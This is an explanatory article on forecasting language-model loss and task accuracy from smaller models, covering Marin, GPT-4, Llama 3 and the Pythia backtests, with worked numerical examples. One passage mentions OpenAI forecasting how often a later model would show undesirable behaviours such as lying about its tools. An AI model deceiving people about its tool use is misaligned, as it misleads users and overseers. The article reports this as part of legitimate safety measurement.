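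A forecaster who had extended the dense curve would have done much worse. Hall puts the theoretical speed-up of the 129-billion-parameter run over the Delphi recipe at 6.7 times, meaning a dense model would need about 6.7 times the compute to match it. If the reducible loss of a dense model at 10²³ FLOP is 0.8 nats and falls with an exponent of −0.15, a 6.7-fold advantage lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats, roughly nine times the largest error consistent with Marin's 1%. The same thing happens with task scores. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball used a tenth of the compute of the team's older dense model, Marin 32B, and beat it on the evaluations Marin had originally published for that model. A gap in compute is a good measure of the distance between models only if they share a recipe. If the target uses a new recipe, the tester should either include small models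 trained with it or accept that the test partly measures knowledge of architectures.

In August 2026 Marin started a much larger run, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion active, and 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before launch the team publicly forecast its loss on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources, using runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) presented this forecast as a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. By the time the run finished on 5 November, the team had changed the mixture of training text and lengthened the passages the model reads at once. These changes are sensible if the aim is a good model, but they make the forecast harder to score, because a lower loss than forecast could come from the improvements or from an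 error in the curve. In a test of forecasters, the target's recipe has to stay fixed once they commit to a forecast, or the tester has to tell them about the changes in advance.

Marin also chose its designs partly for their predictability. Dial writes that a preregistered forecast is meaningful only if the team is confident that the architecture will scale predictably, and that a large departure from the two earlier models would have needed a bigger advantage to justify it. The team spent the weeks before launch looking for problems in small runs. In one early design, raising one learning rate by 20% increased the largest spikes in the training signal from about 6 times the median to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased them to about 700 times. In another test, removing a penalty on extreme outputs made the loss blow up when a model trained on far more text than usual. Marin fixed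 both problems before the large run. Its forecasting results therefore come from models carefully designed to be predictable, and a tester who picks a target from another source should expect larger errors.

### Why the probability of wrong answers matters

This forecasting accuracy does not automatically carry over to task scores. Marin Community report that accuracy on Delphi's benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even as the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. All 81 visible models are below that threshold, and the target is at a hundred times that compute.

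Marin forecast accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) in two steps, broadly as Meta did for Llama 3. The first step used the Delphi models to forecast the probability that the target would give to correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, this was measured by the log-probability of each option, and for problems where the model writes its own answer, by the bits per byte it would need to encode a correct one. The second step converted these measures into accuracy with an S-curve fitted to the outside models, which included versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo.

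Even if the S-curve is right, the second step can turn a small error in the first into a large one. Suppose accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% as the encoding cost falls by 0.2 bits per byte. In the middle of the climb, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted accuracy by about 5.5 points. Where accuracy is still 1%, the same error changes it by only 0.2 points. Targets in the middle of the climb are therefore the hardest to forecast, and people's forecasts will differ most on them.

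On multiple-choice tasks the S-curve itself is a further problem, because accuracy does not depend only on the probability of the correct answer. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option more probability than any of the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this as a main reason for poor forecasts, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A made-up question with four options shows how it works:

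| | Visible model | Target, first case | Target, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Correct option's share of the four | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| Model's answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The probabilities add up to much less than 100% because the model could have continued the text in many other ways. In both cases the probability of the correct option doubles, so the loss on it falls from 3.9 to 3.2 nats. A forecaster who predicted that fall perfectly would still not know whether the target model would answer the question correctly.

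Larger models often give more probability to wrong options as well as to the correct one. Asked for the capital of Australia, a very small model may spread its probability over many kinds of words. A somewhat larger one has learned that the answer should be an Australian city, which raises the probability of both Canberra and Sydney. Whether Canberra is more probable than Sydney depends on the difference between two rising quantities, which is harder to forecast than either one. Suppose the log-probability of the correct option rises from −4.0 to −3.0 and that of its rival from −3.8 to −3.1. The correct option goes from 0.2 behind to 0.1 ahead. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.1 too low for the correct option and 0.1 too high for the rival has misjudged each change by less than 15%, but will wrongly predict that the rival stays ahead.

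Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores track compute on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer, converted it to a probability, then to its share among the options, and finally to accuracy. The relationship with compute weakened at each step, and much of the weakening came from including the wrong options. They suggested that forecasters also model how the probability of particular wrong answers changes with scale.

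This is quite promising for a tester who wants to measure understanding. People who wrote the question, or who know which misconceptions are common in the training text, have information about the wrong options that a curve for the correct option leaves out. However, someone could also fit a separate trend to each wrong option using the visible models' probabilities. If the tester publishes those probabilities, the baseline should include this fit. The mechanism applies less directly to GSM8K, which has no fixed list of wrong answers and where a model can make a mistake at any step of its working.

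### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

The favourable results on selected tasks don't show how common such tasks are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used data from Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On some of the others, scores were too noisy to show a trend or showed none, and on some they jumped suddenly or got worse.

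Gadre and colleagues had successfully forecast an average across tasks from the same collection of models. The two findings are compatible because the 17 tasks in that average had been filtered for above-chance scores and averaging smoothed out many of their irregularities, whereas Lourie and colleagues kept the difficult tasks and looked at each one separately. Their 39% describes the shape of the relationship between loss and task performance, not the proportion of forecasts that would succeed at any particular gap. A noisy task may still be easy to forecast to within ten points, and forecasts may fail on a smooth task if its curve bends just beyond the observed range.

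The percentage would probably be different in another collection, too. Lourie and colleagues found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could completely change the trend. Smooth scaling on a task in one series of models is therefore only weak evidence that the task will scale smoothly in the next. A tester should check whether the trend is smooth among the visible models in use, and decide beforehand which text to measure the loss on.

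A single average loss may be too crude a summary for many of these tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all the tokens in a text hides useful changes in the loss on particular tokens. For example, two models with the same average loss might differ greatly on the tokens that matter for arithmetic. The paper also argues that no simple family of curves fits every task. It instead uses a neural network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens. If this kind of method works across a wide gap, some tasks that now look unpredictable will turn out to be predictable from the visible models.

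## How GPT-4 was forecast from a thousandth of its compute

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published two forecasts made across much wider scale gaps than those covered so far. One was for the model's loss on computer code, and the other for how often it would solve a group of programming problems. OpenAI made both forecasts by fitting trends, and judged both accurate.

OpenAI's reasons were mainly practical. A developer can train a small model many times to find good settings, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore rebuilt its training system so that methods that worked in small runs would also work in large ones. According to its launch post, *GPT-4*, the company trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the new system and fixed the bugs it found. GPT-4 was then the first large model whose training performance OpenAI could predict accurately in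 advance. As with Marin's models, the forecasts came from a recipe that the developers had designed to be predictable and had already tested at large scale.

### The size of each gap

The abstract of the technical report describes the visible models as having "no more than 1/1,000th the compute" of GPT-4. The passage on coding instead uses the phrase "at most 1,000× less compute", which, read literally, would allow a model with half of GPT-4's compute and exclude one with a ten-thousandth. The charts support the abstract. Their axes show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, with labels starting at one ten-billionth for loss and one millionth for coding. OpenAI would have had no reason to extend the axes that far if all the visible models had used more than a thousandth.

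On those axes, the largest visible model is at or below 0.0001 for the loss forecast and 0.001 for the coding forecast, so the scale gaps are at least four and three orders of magnitude. They could be somewhat wider, because OpenAI gave round limits and did not list each model's compute. If the smallest models are near the left-hand end of each chart, the visible models span about six orders of magnitude for loss and three for coding, compared with only two for Delphi.

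OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than 70 times the compute of Delphi's largest visible models. OpenAI's forecasters therefore predicted across a wider gap than Delphi's, but from much stronger models. A tester who used the same thousandfold gap with a smaller target might find that all the visible models scored at chance.

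### The loss forecast

OpenAI used the curve from the first section, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and says it used no partial results from the run.

OpenAI measured loss on its internal codebase, which was large, convenient and absent from the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has often seen a public test text, or something close to it, so a low loss on that text may reflect memorization. OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures when models differ greatly in compute.

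A ten-thousandfold gap is a fairly demanding test of the constant c, the irreducible loss. Suppose the largest visible model has a loss of 2.0 bits per word, of which 0.8 is irreducible, and the rest falls with compute with an exponent of −0.12. One forecaster uses this true curve. Another leaves out c and fits a plain power law that matches the true curve's value and slope at that model. Across a tenfold gap, their forecasts are nearly the same, at 1.71 and 1.69 bits. Across a ten-thousandfold gap, they are 1.20 and 1.03, so the second forecast is 14% too low. An accurate forecast across the larger gap is therefore evidence that the forecaster has the curve's shape roughly right, which a tenfold gap could not provide.

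The accuracy of OpenAI's forecast is harder to judge, because the company published a chart and the phrase "high accuracy" but no error figure. The chart's vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word, and the *Retrospective* puts GPT-4's loss at about 1.2. An error of 0.05 bits would be about 4% of that loss but only 1% of the height of the axis, so a reader would hardly see it. Marin's 0.2% error for Delphi would look the same on such a chart as an error 20 times larger.

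### Measuring progress before it shows in the score

The coding forecast used HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check whether they work. The usual score is the share of problems that a model solves, often in a single attempt. OpenAI instead estimated the pass rate on each problem, meaning the probability that one attempt succeeds, by letting the models try many times. It then took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms, and fitted a power law:

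−(mean of log pass rate at compute C) = αC^−k

Here α and k are fitted constants. The formula has the same form as Apple's, except that Apple took the logarithm of a benchmark's overall accuracy, while OpenAI averaged the logarithms for individual problems.

A made-up set of 23 equally difficult problems illustrates the advantage. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the negative log pass rate by 0.75:

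| Compute, as a fraction of the target's | Negative log pass rate | Pass rate | Problems solved in one attempt each, on average | Successes in 10,000 attempts at one problem, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 8.0 | 0.03% | 0.01 | 3 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 6.0 | 0.25% | 0.06 | 25 |
| One ten-thousandth | 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.3 | 111 |
| One thousandth | 3.4 | 3.4% | 0.8 | 342 |
| Target | 1.4 | 24% | 5.5 | 2,408 |

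With one attempt per problem, the three smallest models would probably all score zero, and the fourth would score zero almost half the time, so the scores would show little or no progress. With 10,000 attempts, the measured pass rate rises about a hundredfold from the smallest to the largest visible model, and the logarithms of the pass rates follow a curve that a forecaster can extend. Like the hints in the Delphi forecasts, repeated attempts raise small models' scores above zero.

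OpenAI did not explain why the relationship should be a power law. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived a similar formula from the behaviour of loss. The probability of writing a particular program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If every token's loss falls towards zero as a power law with the same exponent, so does the sum. For example, a program of 50 tokens with an average loss of 0.1 nats has a negative log probability of 5, so the model writes it 0.7% of the time. Halving the loss raises that to 8%, and halving it again raises it to 29%.

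The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than the others, that nothing about its tokens is inherently unpredictable, and that predictions of those tokens all improve at the same rate. None of these assumptions is strictly true of programs, which can usually be correct in many ways. Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which performance accelerated more than the formula allows.

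They made the first open attempt to check OpenAI's result. They trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and had each one retry a problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Their forecast of the largest model's HumanEval performance was off by 0.05%. However, the models used to make the forecast included one with 1.5 billion parameters, and training text grew in proportion to model size, so the gap in compute was less than threefold. The result supports the formula but provides little evidence about a thousandfold gap. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, later found a related formula reliable only within about two orders of magnitude.

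The measure also differs from the average pass rate, the score most people care about. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%. A model that solves them 10% and 9% of the time averages 9.5%. Both models have the same mean log pass rate. To turn OpenAI's forecast into an average pass rate, a forecaster would also have to know how much the target model's pass rate will vary between problems. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's score.

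### Which problems counted

OpenAI applied the formula only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. A pass rate of zero has an infinite negative logarithm, so a single unsolved problem would make the average meaningless. The forecaster can't safely replace the zero with a small guess either, because a problem that a model fails 1,000 times in a row might have a pass rate of one in 2,000, which gives a negative log pass rate of 7.6, or one in a billion, which gives 20.7.

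HumanEval has 164 problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and divided the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Grouping makes sense because a single curve can fit the whole set badly. As Hu and colleagues point out, a small model may already solve the easy questions almost every time while still failing nearly all the hard ones.

OpenAI plotted only the third-easiest group, a set of 23 problems (14% of the benchmark) for which it could accurately measure the pass rates of several smaller models. It reported that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group, but it gave no figures for these five.

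The forecast missed on the easiest problems, even though small models provide the most information about those. One possible cause is that the formula predicts a pass rate near 100% given enough compute, while an ambiguous description or a faulty test could keep even an excellent model below that. This limit would hardly affect small models' results, because they fail for so many other reasons. Someone who had read the problems might have noticed such flaws and made a better forecast than the trend fit.

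The sorting could also have contributed, because the easiest group may include problems that happened to suit the smaller models more than GPT-4. But GPT-4 should then have done better than forecast in the hardest group, and OpenAI mentions no large miss there.

OpenAI grouped the problems using the smaller models' results, so GPT-4's results could not influence the grouping. Leaving out the 15 hardest problems is a bigger limitation for anyone testing understanding. There may have been almost no trend to extend on those problems, so a forecaster would have needed some other knowledge to predict the results correctly. OpenAI had good reason to exclude them because it wanted reliable forecasts. A tester would want to keep at least some of them and score them separately, perhaps as yes-or-no questions about whether the target can solve each problem at all.

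### What the forecasts test

OpenAI registered the coding forecasts before GPT-4 finished training and says they used only information available before training began. This makes them stronger evidence than a backtest. But OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, about seven months after training ended, going by the August 2022 completion date in the *Retrospective*. It does not say that anyone outside the company held an earlier copy, so readers have to trust its account of what it forecast and when.

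The coding result probably shows that OpenAI had estimated the slope well. In the example above, the negative log pass rate shrinks by a factor of 0.75 with each tenfold increase in compute. The target's true pass rate is 24%, but a factor of 0.70 would give a forecast of 31%, and a factor of 0.80 would give 18%. Errors of that size would be visible on OpenAI's chart, whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 5. Smaller errors might not be, especially at high pass rates. If the target solved every problem 90% of the time and the forecast was 80%, the two points would be 0.12 apart, or about 2% of the chart's height.

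There was also no rival forecaster, and OpenAI reported no error for a simpler method. OpenAI's forecast would get a skill score of exactly zero because it was itself the trend fit. On those 23 problems, a thousandfold gap left very little for an informed forecaster to improve on, so the zero isn't a criticism of the forecast. Most of the insight had gone into choosing the measure and the problems, and a tester who publishes both in advance has already revealed much of it.

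OpenAI also chose the recipe, the benchmark, the problems and which group of them to plot, and it could decide whether to publish the result. HumanEval suits the method unusually well because guessing almost never produces a working program. Hu and colleagues restricted their own method to tasks where random guessing scores zero. OpenAI warned that some capabilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task where smaller models got worse with scale but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

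Outsiders cannot repeat the fit with another curve because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. These may be good reasons to withhold those details, but listing each visible model's relative compute and score would have revealed much less and let others calculate a baseline.

The closest thing to a rival forecast came from outside the company and was for a different benchmark, MMLU. The *Retrospective* reviews this forecast, which its author made in February 2023, a month before the release, using published scaling laws and results from earlier models. It predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecast assumed about a quarter of the training compute that Epoch AI later estimated, so some of the 7-point miss may have come from the compute figure rather than the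 curve. In a test across scale, the tester can remove this ambiguity by telling every forecaster the target model's compute.

People also disagreed about how to score that forecast. Its author called it fairly accurate, with an error of 8.1% of the true score, while a commenter replied that it implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave. Both calculations are correct. The choice of error measure matters most when the target score is near the top of the scale, which is more likely across a wide gap. The tester should therefore choose the measure before seeing any forecasts.

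### Forecasts for later models

In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models. It does not appear to have published a comparable set since. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), released that December, promised research on how dangerous capabilities change with scale and made forecasts part of the company's safety rules. For example, if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a "high" level of risk, it would have to strengthen security by the time the model reached that level. The document includes an invented scenario in which such a forecast triggers a review, but no numerical forecast for a real model.

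GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an obvious opportunity to test this kind of forecast again. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model matched what predictable scaling would suggest, but he said this after training and gave no earlier forecast to compare it with. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes its developers as saying that their internal codebase was still the best text to test on and that they could predict the loss. They were much vaguer about what a lower loss would bring, describing the gains in intelligence as "intangible, amazing, mysterious".

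OpenAI did register forecasts for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In June 2026 it reported that it had forecast how often the model would show 20 types of undesirable behaviour in real use, such as lying about tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* adds that the researchers fixed these estimates before looking at any usage data. They made the estimates by running the finished model in simulated conversations based on real traffic, so the scale gap was zero and the difficulty was in making simulated use resemble real use.

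The later paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes the baselines that the GPT-4 forecasts lacked. It compares the simulation with rates from earlier real-world use and with tests on deliberately difficult prompts. For behaviours whose frequency had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the simulation beat the earlier rates in 8 of 11 cases and the difficult prompts in all 4. Counting only these behaviours favours the simulation in the first comparison, because using earlier rates amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed a lot. A fairer comparison would also count the behaviours that stayed about the same.

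## How Llama 3 was forecast across a 3,800-fold gap

In July 2024 Meta released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The accompanying technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes how Meta forecast the model's benchmark scores, using ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, as an example. The forecast had two steps. One used only small models, the largest of which had 3,800 times less compute than the target model. The other also used older models that were much closer to the target.

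### From compute to answer loss to accuracy

Meta forecast accuracy from compute through an intermediate measure, as Ai2 and Marin later did. This measure, here called "answer loss", is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

Meta trained small models at ten compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It tried several model sizes at each budget and identified the one with the lowest loss. It then fitted a straight line to the answer losses of these best-sized models:

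L(C) = p − s × log₁₀ C

Here L is answer loss, C is training compute, and p and s are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the answer loss by s.

For the accuracy step, Meta fitted an S-curve that converts answer loss into accuracy. It did not print the formula, but Bhagia and colleagues, who borrowed this step for Ai2's ladder, used one equivalent to

Accuracy(L) = f + (m − f) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

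where f is the score for guessing, m is the level at which accuracy stops rising, L₀ is the answer loss halfway up the climb, and k sets how steep the climb is. Meta fitted this curve to the small models together with Llama 2, its previous generation of models.

To illustrate with invented losses, suppose the best model at 10²² FLOP has an answer loss of 1.32, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.033. The target used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3.58 orders of magnitude more, so its forecast answer loss is 1.32 − 3.58 × 0.033 = 1.202. If f is 25%, m is 100%, k is 40 and L₀ is 1.29, the S-curve gives an accuracy of 97.8% at that loss.

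### Only one step crossed the full gap

The line from compute to answer loss covers a factor of 3,800, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, which Meta rounds up to four. The accuracy step covers much less because it also uses Llama 2 models. The largest of these has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹²) = 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecast therefore has a nominal gap of 3,800, but the actual gap between the target and the largest model that informed the forecast is about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude.

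The difference matters because small models may contain very little information about the upper part of the S-curve. The invented example can be extended with a second S-curve that levels off at 70% instead of 100% (with k at 45 and L₀ at 1.31):

| Invented example | Answer loss | Accuracy if the curve levels off at 100% | Accuracy if it levels off at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 10²¹ FLOP | 1.353 | 30.6% | 30.7% |
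| Largest small model, 10²² FLOP | 1.320 | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| Older, larger model | 1.260 | 82.6% | 65.7% |
| Target | 1.202 | 97.8% | 69.7% |

The two curves differ by at most half a point at the small models' losses, too little to tell which is right with any realistic number of exam questions, but their forecasts for the target are 28 points apart. A single older model that scores around 83% is enough to show which curve is right.

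Llama 2 is an imperfect substitute for a larger model from the same series, since Meta trained it on a different mixture of text and with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3's tokens are longer, averaging 3.94 characters against Llama 2's 3.17. A Llama 3 model that predicts a passage as well per character as a Llama 2 model will therefore have a loss per token about 24% higher. Meta plotted answer loss per character, which removes this difference.

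Differences in the mix of training text are harder to correct for. Meta had to assume that a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model with the same loss on the correct answer would get the same score, even if one gave more probability to plausible wrong answers.

Even the figure of 50 is only a rough measure of how close Llama 2 was, because models trained with similar compute can differ in ability. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took nearly the same compute as the largest Llama 2 model. Yet it scored 78.6% on ARC Challenge, against 85.3% for the Llama 2 model, according to Meta's model card. The smaller model did worse because Meta had heavily over-trained it.

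For the accuracy step of Ai2's ladder, Bhagia and colleagues fitted an S-curve to small models only, and added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to stop the fit from breaking down. On ARC Challenge, they forecast 51.5% for the 7-billion-parameter target, which scored 61.9%, and 52.7% for the 13-billion one, which scored 63.8%. Even with the targets' true answer losses, the S-curve's forecasts would have been about 4.7 and 3.5 points too low. Larger models in the accuracy step would therefore have helped, but the loss step caused the rest of the error, which was more than half in both cases.

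The two projects probably posed the questions differently, though. Ai2 compared the probabilities of the full text of each option. In the other common format, the prompt lists all the options with letters and the model has to pick one, which models generally cannot do until they have several billion parameters. Meta does not specify the format for its forecast, but its 8-billion-parameter model scored far above Ai2's 7-billion one, which suggests that Meta used the letter format. If so, many of Meta's small models probably scored near chance, and Llama 2 supplied most of the evidence about how accuracy climbs.

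### The result on ARC Challenge

Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and said it only slightly underestimated the final model, but published neither the forecast score nor the error. The final model scored 96.1% before any fine-tuning, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.1 points. The accuracy axis on Meta's chart runs from 30% to 100%, so an underestimate of three points would span about 4% of its height. An error of one or two points is plausible, but outsiders cannot score the forecast precisely.

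Like OpenAI with GPT-4, Meta published the forecast together with the result, and it did not say when it had made the forecast.

Meta also did not report the error in each step. Errors in the two steps can cancel, as they did for Ai2 on Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations. Given the 7-billion-parameter model's true answer loss, the S-curve's forecast was about 2.8 points too high. But the first step had predicted too high a loss, so the complete forecast was only 1.2 points too low, which would have made both steps look more accurate than they were to a reader who saw only the final error.

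### Little room below the ceiling

ARC Challenge was once very hard. Its creators built it from questions that two simple algorithms got wrong, and none of the systems they tested in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) did significantly better than guessing. By 2024 the best models were close to a perfect score, and a forecaster could have done well without any small models at all. Published scores give a rough idea of how well:

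| Simple rule | Forecast | Error against 96.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the score of the largest Llama 2 model | 85.3% | 10.8 points too low |
| Go halfway from that score to 100% | 92.7% | 3.4 points too low |
| Repeat the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | 93.0% | 3.1 points too low |
| Extend a curve through the three Llama 2 models | 98.6% | 2.5 points too high |
| Assume the target will match GPT-4 | 96.3% | 0.2 points too high |

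The curve in the fourth row uses the two-constant formula of Krajewski and colleagues, with their correction for guessing. The scores come from slightly different test runs, but this should not matter much, since Meta's two sets of figures for the smaller Llama 3 models agree to within about a point. Choosing rules after seeing the answer is also unfair to Meta, since few people would have known in advance that copying GPT-4's score would work so well. Still, picking a number at random between 85.3% and 100% would have missed by only about 4.5 points on average.

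How skilful Meta looks then depends on the baseline. If its forecast were 2 points too low, its skill score would be 0.81 against the rule of repeating Llama 2's score, 0.20 against the curve through the Llama 2 models, and −9 against the GPT-4 rule. The last figure is meaningless because the GPT-4 rule's error is smaller than the noise in the target's score. With 1,172 exam questions, chance alone accounts for the whole confidence interval of ±1.1 points. A tester should therefore calculate the baseline's likely error before accepting a benchmark, and drop the benchmark if that error is not several times larger than the noise.

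The ceiling also hides mistakes in the loss step. In the invented example, a forecaster who thinks each tenfold increase in compute lowers answer loss by 0.030 instead of 0.033 will predict 96.8% instead of 97.8%. On a harder exam where the middle of the climb is at a loss of 1.20, the same mistake changes the forecast from 61% to 53%. So Meta's result is compatible with a fairly large error in the loss step, even though that step extrapolated across the whole 3,800-fold gap.

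On other benchmarks, the same gap in compute came with larger or smaller changes in score. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the largest Llama 2 model scored 81.8% and the 405-billion-parameter model 82.2%, so a forecast that repeated the old score would have missed by only 0.4 points. The same rule would have missed by 15.5 points on MMLU and 20.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. The BIG-Bench Hard figure needs some caution, because Meta judged that 95% of that benchmark had similar text in Llama 3's training data. A forecaster might have beaten the curve by knowing about that overlap rather than by understanding how models change with scale.

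ARC Challenge is not always easy to forecast. In the OLMo-3-7B test by Patel and colleagues, their own method missed the score by 2.2 points, and the two older methods missed it by 7.1 and 13.1. The two-step method has also done badly elsewhere. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared a new method, which learns how much weight to give each token, with an S-curve based on correct-answer loss, as in Llama 3. The S-curve's typical error was about 18 points on MMLU and HellaSwag, 29 on BIG-Bench Hard and 31 on GSM8K, while the new method's errors were between 4 and 8. People testing their own method have little incentive to tune the rival, so the difference may be exaggerated. But errors this large make it hard to treat one good result on ARC Challenge as evidence that the method works in general.

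### Which models count towards the gap

A tester should require forecasters to list every model they used in any step, with its training compute and the results they took from it. The declared gap should be the target's compute divided by that of the largest model on the list. For Llama 3 the declared gap is 50-fold, and the tester can report the 3,800-fold gap separately as the distance covered by the loss step. The same rule should apply to Marin's task forecasts for Delphi, because they also relied on outside models in the accuracy step. If an outside model used more compute than the target, the declared gap is below one, and the accuracy step may not be extrapolating.

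Forecasters should also state how uncertain each step is. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which follows Meta's method, refits the S-curve to many random resamples of the data and carries the spread of results through to the final forecast. This would show when the small models barely constrain the top of the curve, but it would not reveal a bias that all the resamples share, such as a difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

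Banning larger models from the accuracy step would make the stated gap apply to the whole forecast, but it could make the task impossible if the small models all score at chance. A tester can instead score the steps separately. Forecasters first submit a forecast of the target's answer loss using only the small models. The tester then reveals the true answer loss and asks them to predict the accuracy, with a shared, fixed list of outside models they may use. An error in the loss step can no longer cause or cancel an error in the accuracy step, and each step has its own gap and baseline.

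## How error grows as the gap widens in the Pythia models

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer et al.) probably has the most direct measurement of how forecast error depends on the scale gap. It uses the openly released Pythia models, keeping one target and one benchmark fixed while removing the largest visible models a few at a time. Its trend fits for school mathematics became unreliable when the target had more than about 100 times the compute of the largest visible model. This method is better than comparing the forecasts for Delphi, GPT-4 and Llama 3, because those differed in models, benchmarks and methods, so we can't tell how much of each error came from the gap.

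### One target and many smaller checkpoints

The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The researchers took eight checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each size. They left out some heavily over-trained checkpoints that behaved abnormally in earlier work. The rest span about five orders of magnitude of compute. The target was always the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, which took 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 2.16 × 10²² FLOP to train.

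They tested the checkpoints on 128 randomly chosen GSM8K problems, then repeated the analysis on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Pythia models are weak at mathematics, so each checkpoint attempted each problem at least 16,384 times. If it had not succeeded ten times by then, it made more attempts, up to 32,768 in total. The paper puts the cost of the GSM8K attempts above $112,000, but its calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem, while its text gives 32,000. With 32,000 attempts, the cost is about $11,000, so a tester could afford to repeat the tests on another model family.

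### Pass-at-k

Pass-at-k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) averages it over all problems to get the benchmark's score. Suppose a model solves half the problems 1% of the time and the other half 0.001% of the time. Its score is 0.5% with one attempt, 32% with 100 and 55% with 10,000. The harder half contributes almost nothing until k reaches the thousands, so the choice of k determines which problems the forecast depends on.

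The researchers made n attempts at each problem and estimated pass-at-k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. The estimate is precise for small k but coarse for k = 10,000. A problem that a model never solves in 32,768 attempts counts as 0%, one it solves once counts as 31%, and one it solves twice counts as 52%.

Unlike OpenAI, Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the pass rates before taking the logarithm. That way, an unsolved problem only lowers the average, so they could keep the hard problems.

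### Forecasting from compute alone

Their first formula adds a constant to OpenAI's power law:

−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

C is training compute, and E, A and α are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each number of attempts, k. With one attempt, E is about 2, which would mean no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above e⁻², or 14%. By 100 attempts, E has fallen to roughly zero, which removes this ceiling. The exponent α rises from 0.12 with one attempt to above 0.3 with 10,000. A tenfold increase in compute therefore shrinks the part above E by about a quarter with one attempt and by about half with 10,000.

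For the backtest, the researchers fitted the formula to every checkpoint below a compute limit and forecast the target, then repeated this with different limits. They measured the error in −log(pass@k) as a fraction of the true value. For k of 1 and 100, the error fell as they included larger checkpoints, until the largest was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, and then levelled off at around 10%. For k of 10,000, the largest checkpoint had to be within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, roughly a 30-fold gap, and the paper describes the error there only as below 100%.

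Those percentages are hard to interpret, because they are errors in a logarithm. Some invented pass rates show what they could mean:

| Attempts (k) | Target's true pass rate | Error in −log(pass@k) | Forecast pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.4% or 3.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 57% or 63% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 50% | 95.5% or 98.5% |

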